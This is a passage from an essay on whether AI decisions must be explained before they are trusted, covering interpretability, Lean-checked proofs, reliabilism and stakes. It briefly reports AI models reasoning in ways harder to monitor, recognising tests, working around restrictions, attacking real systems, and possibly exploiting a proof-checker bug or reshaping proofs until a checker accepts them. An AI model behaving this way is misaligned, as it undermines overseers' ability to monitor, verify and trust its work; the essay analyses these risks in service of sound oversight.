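Written reasoning may be getting less useful. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also describes using interpretability to investigate incidents, including attacks by models on real systems, where the main question is often what the model was responding to when it acted. Investigators of an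 incident know which output to explain, while people assessing a model for release have to look for problems that have not happened yet.

Outsiders can rarely repeat this work on the leading commercial models, because most of the methods require access to a model's weights or internal activity.

### Complete mechanisms or partial tools

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying for a full account of how language models work. Those in favour can point to the clock network, where such an account proved possible, and to signs that language models are more orderly inside than they first appeared. Ameisen and colleagues found that larger sets of features were easier to interpret and reproduced the model more accurately. Goodfire argued in a 2026 essay that many single neurons are already understandable, and Shone and Dunlap's results support this. The manual work that limited Nanda's study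 may also be less of an obstacle now that AI agents can do some of it. One such agent helped Shone and Dunlap choose their neurons.

Orgad and colleagues want interpretability research to aim at practical results, but they hold that nobody can fully establish a model's goals without looking inside it. Santos-Grueiro's theorem about the limits of tests supports this claim.

Other researchers now focus mostly on narrower uses. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards specific problems on which it can measure progress. Nanda had earlier worked out the clock network. Anthropic's team, which had aimed at a complete account for years, described a similar shift in December 2026 and now concentrates on work likely to affect safety within 6 to 18 months.

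Their strongest evidence is that partial knowledge of a mechanism often fails to beat simpler methods. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which rewording the prompt or training the model further often controlled its behaviour better than changing its internal activity. Yang cites a 2026 study in which language models made errors even though their internal activity contained the right information almost perfectly, and interventions did not reliably correct them. But a tool that is poor at correcting a model can still be good at revealing its faults, which is what the critics of testing most need.

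The shift in priorities is also only weak evidence that full reverse-engineering is impossible. Lindsey attributes Anthropic's change mainly to present needs, such as examining models that reason without writing and explaining incidents, and the team still does basic research on how models think. The disagreement is largely about how soon researchers could produce a complete account, and whether it would come in time to matter.

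Premise 4, read as a claim about current methods, is false for the clock network and true for large language models. Researchers can often identify some of the steps behind a language model's answer, and occasionally confirm them with an experiment as clear as the swap from Texas to California. For addition, Nanda's team showed that the part of the network they had explained was enough to do the whole task and that the unexplained part could not do it, but no one has yet shown this for a language model.

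## Whether checking a decision requires explaining it

Nobody can yet explain a language model's decisions completely, but people may be able to check some of them without an explanation. Premise 2 allows them to do this only by testing the model's behaviour or by proving that the model has stated properties. The argument also assumes that these two methods are not enough to rely on. A critic can challenge either claim by finding another way to check a decision or cases where people reasonably rely on tests alone.

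### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A mathematical proof is the clearest example of an output that people can check while ignoring the system that produced it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns a function ζ that extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex numbers and is closely tied to the distribution of the primes:

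if ζ(s) = 0, then s is one of −2, −4, −6, … or the real part of s is ½

The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Alpöge did not release a version for people to read. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts a written version at 60,000 pages.

The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they had established:

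1. The formal statement in Mathlib correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people had reported.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. The proof is valid, according to several checking programs, some of which outsiders had written in different programming languages.

None of this required anyone to follow the argument or to know how Claude had found it. The theorem would be just as well established if Claude usually produced nonsense, because the checkers would have rejected a wrong proof. So premise 2 leaves out the option of checking one output without testing the model or proving anything about it.

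Some mathematicians are still unhappy with the result. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs have traditionally contained ideas that people can grasp and pass on, and that a reader could in principle check a proof without trusting anyone else. This is a fair account of what mathematicians lose when they can't read a proof, but it gives them little reason to doubt the theorem. They were certain of the theorem before they could explain it, and the explanation may come later. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, whose own checks of the Lean code all passed, is writing a guide with the help of several AI models. According to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the 265-page second draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims and proves none of them outright.

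### What the check depended on

The check needed an exact statement, and it is easy to get one wrong. Eight days before Alpöge's release, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gave an example that looks like Fermat's last theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean would accept its proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 mathematics papers with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code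 stated the theorem.

The Riemann hypothesis was safer in this respect because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already reported a formal statement of it, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit Alpöge's proof.

Even when the formal statement is exact, checking its proof verifies only the theorem. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that when an AI translates a written proof into Lean, a successful check may be no evidence that the written proof is correct, because the AI can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The paper reports that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The criticism doesn't affect Alpöge's proof, because the Lean community certified the code and made no claim about any written version. It would matter a great deal if a company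 checked a formal translation of a model's reasons for a decision and then presented the original reasons as verified.

The check also needed a checker that people could trust. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean's *kernel*, the core program that checks proofs, accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited a programming mistake in the kernel. A version of an independent checker that was a week out of date had also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated mistake in that checker. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the second mistake.

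Lean's developers corrected the kernel quickly. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes their next step, a new checker that comes with a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision, and the official kernel checked the proof. The proof assumes that a standard form of set theory is consistent, and it can't exclude faults in the software that turns the checker into a running program. To guard against those faults, the developers made a second version in another programming language. People still have to trust a handful of programs, but anyone can inspect them, and the same programs are used for every theorem.

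Checking a proof also depended on the proof doing nothing while it waited to be checked. The Lean community ran its checkers on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original could not interfere.

### Decisions that nobody can state exactly

A few practical decisions come close to meeting these conditions. If a program assigns nurses to shifts, a hospital can check by computer, before the rota takes effect, that every shift has enough staff and that nobody works two nights in a row. It doesn't need to know how the program found the rota.

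Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, argues that a complete check is possible only for properties that people can specify formally. Yin distinguishes confirming that a proposed answer is correct from confirming that nothing is missing. Take the equation

x² − 5x + 6 = 0

Substituting x = 2 into x² − 5x + 6 = 0 gives 4 − 10 + 6 = 0, so 2 is a solution. Repeating this check won't reveal that 3 is also a solution. Showing that there are no others requires the theorem that a quadratic equation has at most two solutions. There is no such theorem for illnesses. A laboratory test can confirm that a patient has pneumonia, but no list of tests can confirm that she has nothing else that matters. Yin concludes that diagnosis and fact-checking can at best establish correctness against some trusted reference.

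Yin's evidence is modest. The paper classifies 17 earlier works, 11 of them from their abstracts alone, and its case studies mainly illustrate the idea. But the central point doesn't depend on this evidence, because a complete check needs a complete account of what would count as a mistake. People can sometimes give such an account for part of a decision. For example, hospital software could check a prescription against every allergy in the patient's record, but it would miss any that nobody had recorded.

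Yin also warns against using one language model to check another, because the two may make the same mistakes. Lean's checkers avoid this problem, since they apply fixed rules of logic no matter which model wrote the proof.

The decision to send a pneumonia patient home depends on whether the patient "will do well at home". That phrase has no formal definition, no program can check it, and the patient has already left by the time anyone finds out. The same problems apply to the office assistant's decision about whether to cancel an interview. For decisions like these, people have to return to premise 2 and ask whether tests are enough.

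### Trusting a process because it is reliable

Some philosophers think that good evidence of reliability is enough. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend *computational reliabilism*, which they developed for computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to follow. Its main principle is:

if a reliable process leads a person to believe p, that person is justified in believing p

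A process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs. Durán and Formanek borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A good espresso from a bad machine is just luck, but one from a reliable machine gives the drinker reason to expect another good one tomorrow, even if the drinker doesn't know how the machine works.

Somebody does have to show that the process is reliable, and Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence: checks of the program against its mathematical model and against measurements, agreement between differently built models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Epidemiologists used the second source when they simulated an epidemic in Italy with two very different models, one of which represented individual people, and compared the results. Each source of evidence has to be reliable too, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say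 where this chain ends.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and holds that a test score alone does not justify believing a system's output. One example is a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people using more than 1,850 identity photographs. It scored about 0.95. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had probably not just memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that anyone could justifiably believe its verdicts, because what counts as a crime depends on law and society, and nothing in criminology supports reading criminality from a face.

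This makes the theory more plausible but less of an alternative to explanation. Under the theory, we don't need an account of the model, but we still need some account of the phenomenon. Sullivan took a similar position when she argued that link uncertainty matters more than opacity.

The main objection is distribution shift. Durán and Formanek write that a process reliable in one situation is very likely to be reliable in a similar one, other things being equal. But it is hard to know which situations are similar. Durán accepts that a model may be reliable only locally. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

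This difficulty is an instance of what philosophers call the *generality problem*. Any single prediction belongs to many processes at once, and these can differ in reliability. When the pneumonia network gave an asthmatic patient a low score, it was predicting deaths among hospital patients, which it did well. It was also predicting deaths among asthmatics whom doctors might send home, which it probably did very badly. Its record supports the prediction only under the first description. To know which description matters, a doctor has to know that the network relies on asthma and that asthmatics usually get intensive care. Reliability can therefore justify trusting a system without understanding how it works, but deciding which cases that trust should cover often takes some understanding.

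Updates make this harder, because a good record may belong to an earlier version of the model. When a doctor and a model disagree, a reliabilist can tell the doctor to defer to whichever is more reliable, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that this doesn't yet resolve the disagreement, since most experts don't go as far as calling the models superior. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes the reasons reliability provides as *defeasible*, meaning that new information can override them. On that reading, a doctor who knows about the intensive care could reject the network's advice without abandoning reliabilism.

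### Medicines that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments no one can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without being sure why it helps. London thinks careful evidence of accuracy can matter more than an explanation, partly because medical explanations are so often wrong.

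A trial of heart drugs supports him. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors gave them drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The drugs did suppress the beats, but when researchers compared two of them with a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The trial showed that the drugs were killing patients, even though the doctors had a sensible explanation for why they should help.

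London's argument supports randomised trials more strongly than the tests developers usually run. A trial gives the treatment to some patients and not others, so it measures what happens when doctors act on a decision. The pneumonia researchers had only records of patients given the usual care. A hospital could run a trial in which doctors see a network's advice for a random half of their patients, and the result would be good evidence about the advice even if nobody could explain how the network produced it.

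Change over time also weakens the analogy between drugs and models. Aspirin is the same chemical every year, and human bodies respond to it much as they did a century ago. When a drug's target does change, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, old trials stop being a good guide and doctors have to keep testing. Hospitals, patient populations and software change faster than bodies do, and a developer can alter a model overnight.

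Drugs also have no aims, and they can't detect that they are in a trial or look for a way around an obstacle. This difference matters little for a network that only scores X-rays, but a great deal for an agent. Language models often recognise tests, and agents have worked around restrictions to finish a task, so even a well-designed trial may fail to measure what an agent would do outside it.

### People are opaque too

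Another reply is that we trust doctors, judges and pilots without seeing into their brains, and that their explanations are not always right. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. From left to right, 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the shoppers chose each pair, so position apparently made a large difference. The shoppers gave reasons such as the quality of the knit. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

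In 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they secretly swapped the photographs and asked people to explain a choice they hadn't made. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, many readily explained the choice, and some mentioned features found only in the face they had rejected.

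These results show that people can sincerely give a plausible but false reason for a choice, much as language models gave false reasons in the experiments with planted hints. The choices were trivial ones between similar things, so we can't conclude that a doctor is usually wrong about why she admitted a patient. But refusing to use a model until its stated reasons are always faithful holds it to a higher standard than we hold people.

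But institutions don't rely only on what people report about their own minds. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how American law has dealt with expert agencies whose work judges can't easily follow. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted of one technical case that "when I get so confused, I go with the agency". The law requires agencies to keep records, give reasons and disclose information, and it makes clear who is responsible. A court can then judge whether a decision was plausible without working out whether it was correct. This process checks decisions without fully explaining them, and it can be slow. One revision of an air-quality standard took three years to change a single number, and officials had to process 700,000 comments.

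Little of this transfers directly to models. A record of a model's reasoning is useful only to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its decision. A model cannot be fined or lose its licence, although the company that runs it can. People share a psychology, so we have a fair idea of how a tired or ambitious doctor goes wrong, but we have no comparable experience of language models.

Human mistakes are also more varied. Suppose every doctor and every model has a 1% chance of a serious blind spot. If 1,000 hospitals each rely on a different doctor, about 10 will have the problem. If they all use the same model, the average is still 10, but there is a 99% chance that none will have the problem and a 1% chance that all of them will.

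One large advantage of models is that researchers can give a model the same case a thousand times, changing one detail each time. A judge asked to sentence the same defendant again would remember the first time.

American agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, and Caputo proposes rules to fill some of the gaps as they come to depend on it. Agencies would keep a file on each model's purpose, tests and versions. A large enough update would require a new legal process, which answers one objection to the comparison with drugs. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their models properly. These rules would make tests easier to inspect but not more informative.

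### The cost of being wrong

How much evidence is enough depends on what happens if the decision is wrong. Philosophers call this *inductive risk*. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan argues that when an error would have worse consequences, people need more evidence connecting the model to the world, and they also need to know in more detail, and with more confidence, how the model reaches its answers.

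She applies this to the network that predicts sexual orientation from photographs. People have used theories about reading character from faces to justify racism and eugenics, so she thinks accepting another one would take unusually strong evidence. The higher standard made a difference here, because the network's reliance on grooming showed up only under closer examination with saliency maps. A network that recognizes handwritten digits doesn't need that scrutiny.

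Sullivan writes about when a model helps us understand something. She leaves open whether her account also applies to using a model, and mentions that high stakes might even reduce the need for transparency in some uses. That could happen if an unreadable model saved more lives than a readable one. High stakes clearly require more evidence, and an explanation is one of several sources of it.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the requirement grows. Let B be the benefit of a good decision, C the cost of a bad one and p the chance of a bad one. Using the model is worthwhile on average if

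(1 − p) · B > p · C, which means p < B / (B + C)

The table shows how many failure-free cases would be enough for each of three systems, based on invented costs and the limit from clean test records.

| System | Cost of a failure, as a multiple of the benefit | Acceptable failure rate | Failure-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommender | 1 | 50% | 5 |
| Diagnostic model | 1,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
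| Autonomous agent | 1 billion | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

A viewer doesn't need an explanation to check a film recommender's output. She can watch ten minutes of the film, and if the recommendation was a mistake, she loses those ten minutes. An explanation might be necessary if the concern were that the recommender was gradually changing what millions of people watch. No single viewer could detect that, and a regulator might reasonably want to know what the system was rewarding.

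A diagnostic model can be tested on 3,000 cases, which is an ordinary size for a medical study. The model will make some mistakes, so a hospital would compare its error rate with that of doctors. Suppose it looks for melanoma in photographs of moles. A biopsy can check each melanoma it reports, but nobody does a biopsy on a mole it clears, so a mistake there may go unnoticed for months. The hospital could biopsy a random sample of cleared moles. If it sampled 300 and all showed no cancer, at most about 1% of cleared moles would be cancerous, at 95% confidence.

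That figure would hold only for patients like those in the sample. A hospital that knew its model had learned mainly from images of light skin, as the melanoma network did, could refuse to use it on patients with darker skin or test it on them separately. A partial explanation is useful here mostly for finding where the tests don't apply, and the hospital could do without a complete one.

An autonomous agent is the hardest case because nobody can run three billion realistic tests, the agent may recognise the tests they do run, and its actions take effect before anyone has checked them. People can, however, limit the harm a failure does. If the agent works on a copy of the company's files, has no internet access and needs approval before anything becomes permanent, its worst mistake might do no more harm than a misdiagnosis, and its owners could learn a good deal from a few thousand supervised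 tasks. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis was an extreme example, because mathematicians only had to accept a file they could check.

Such restrictions become harder to keep as people give agents more to do. An agent that maintains a hospital's computer systems needs permission to change them, some changes will be urgent, and no one can list in advance which ones are harmless. Its owners would have good reason to want an explanation of the agent itself, because knowing what it was trying to achieve could help them predict how it would act in situations that no test had included.
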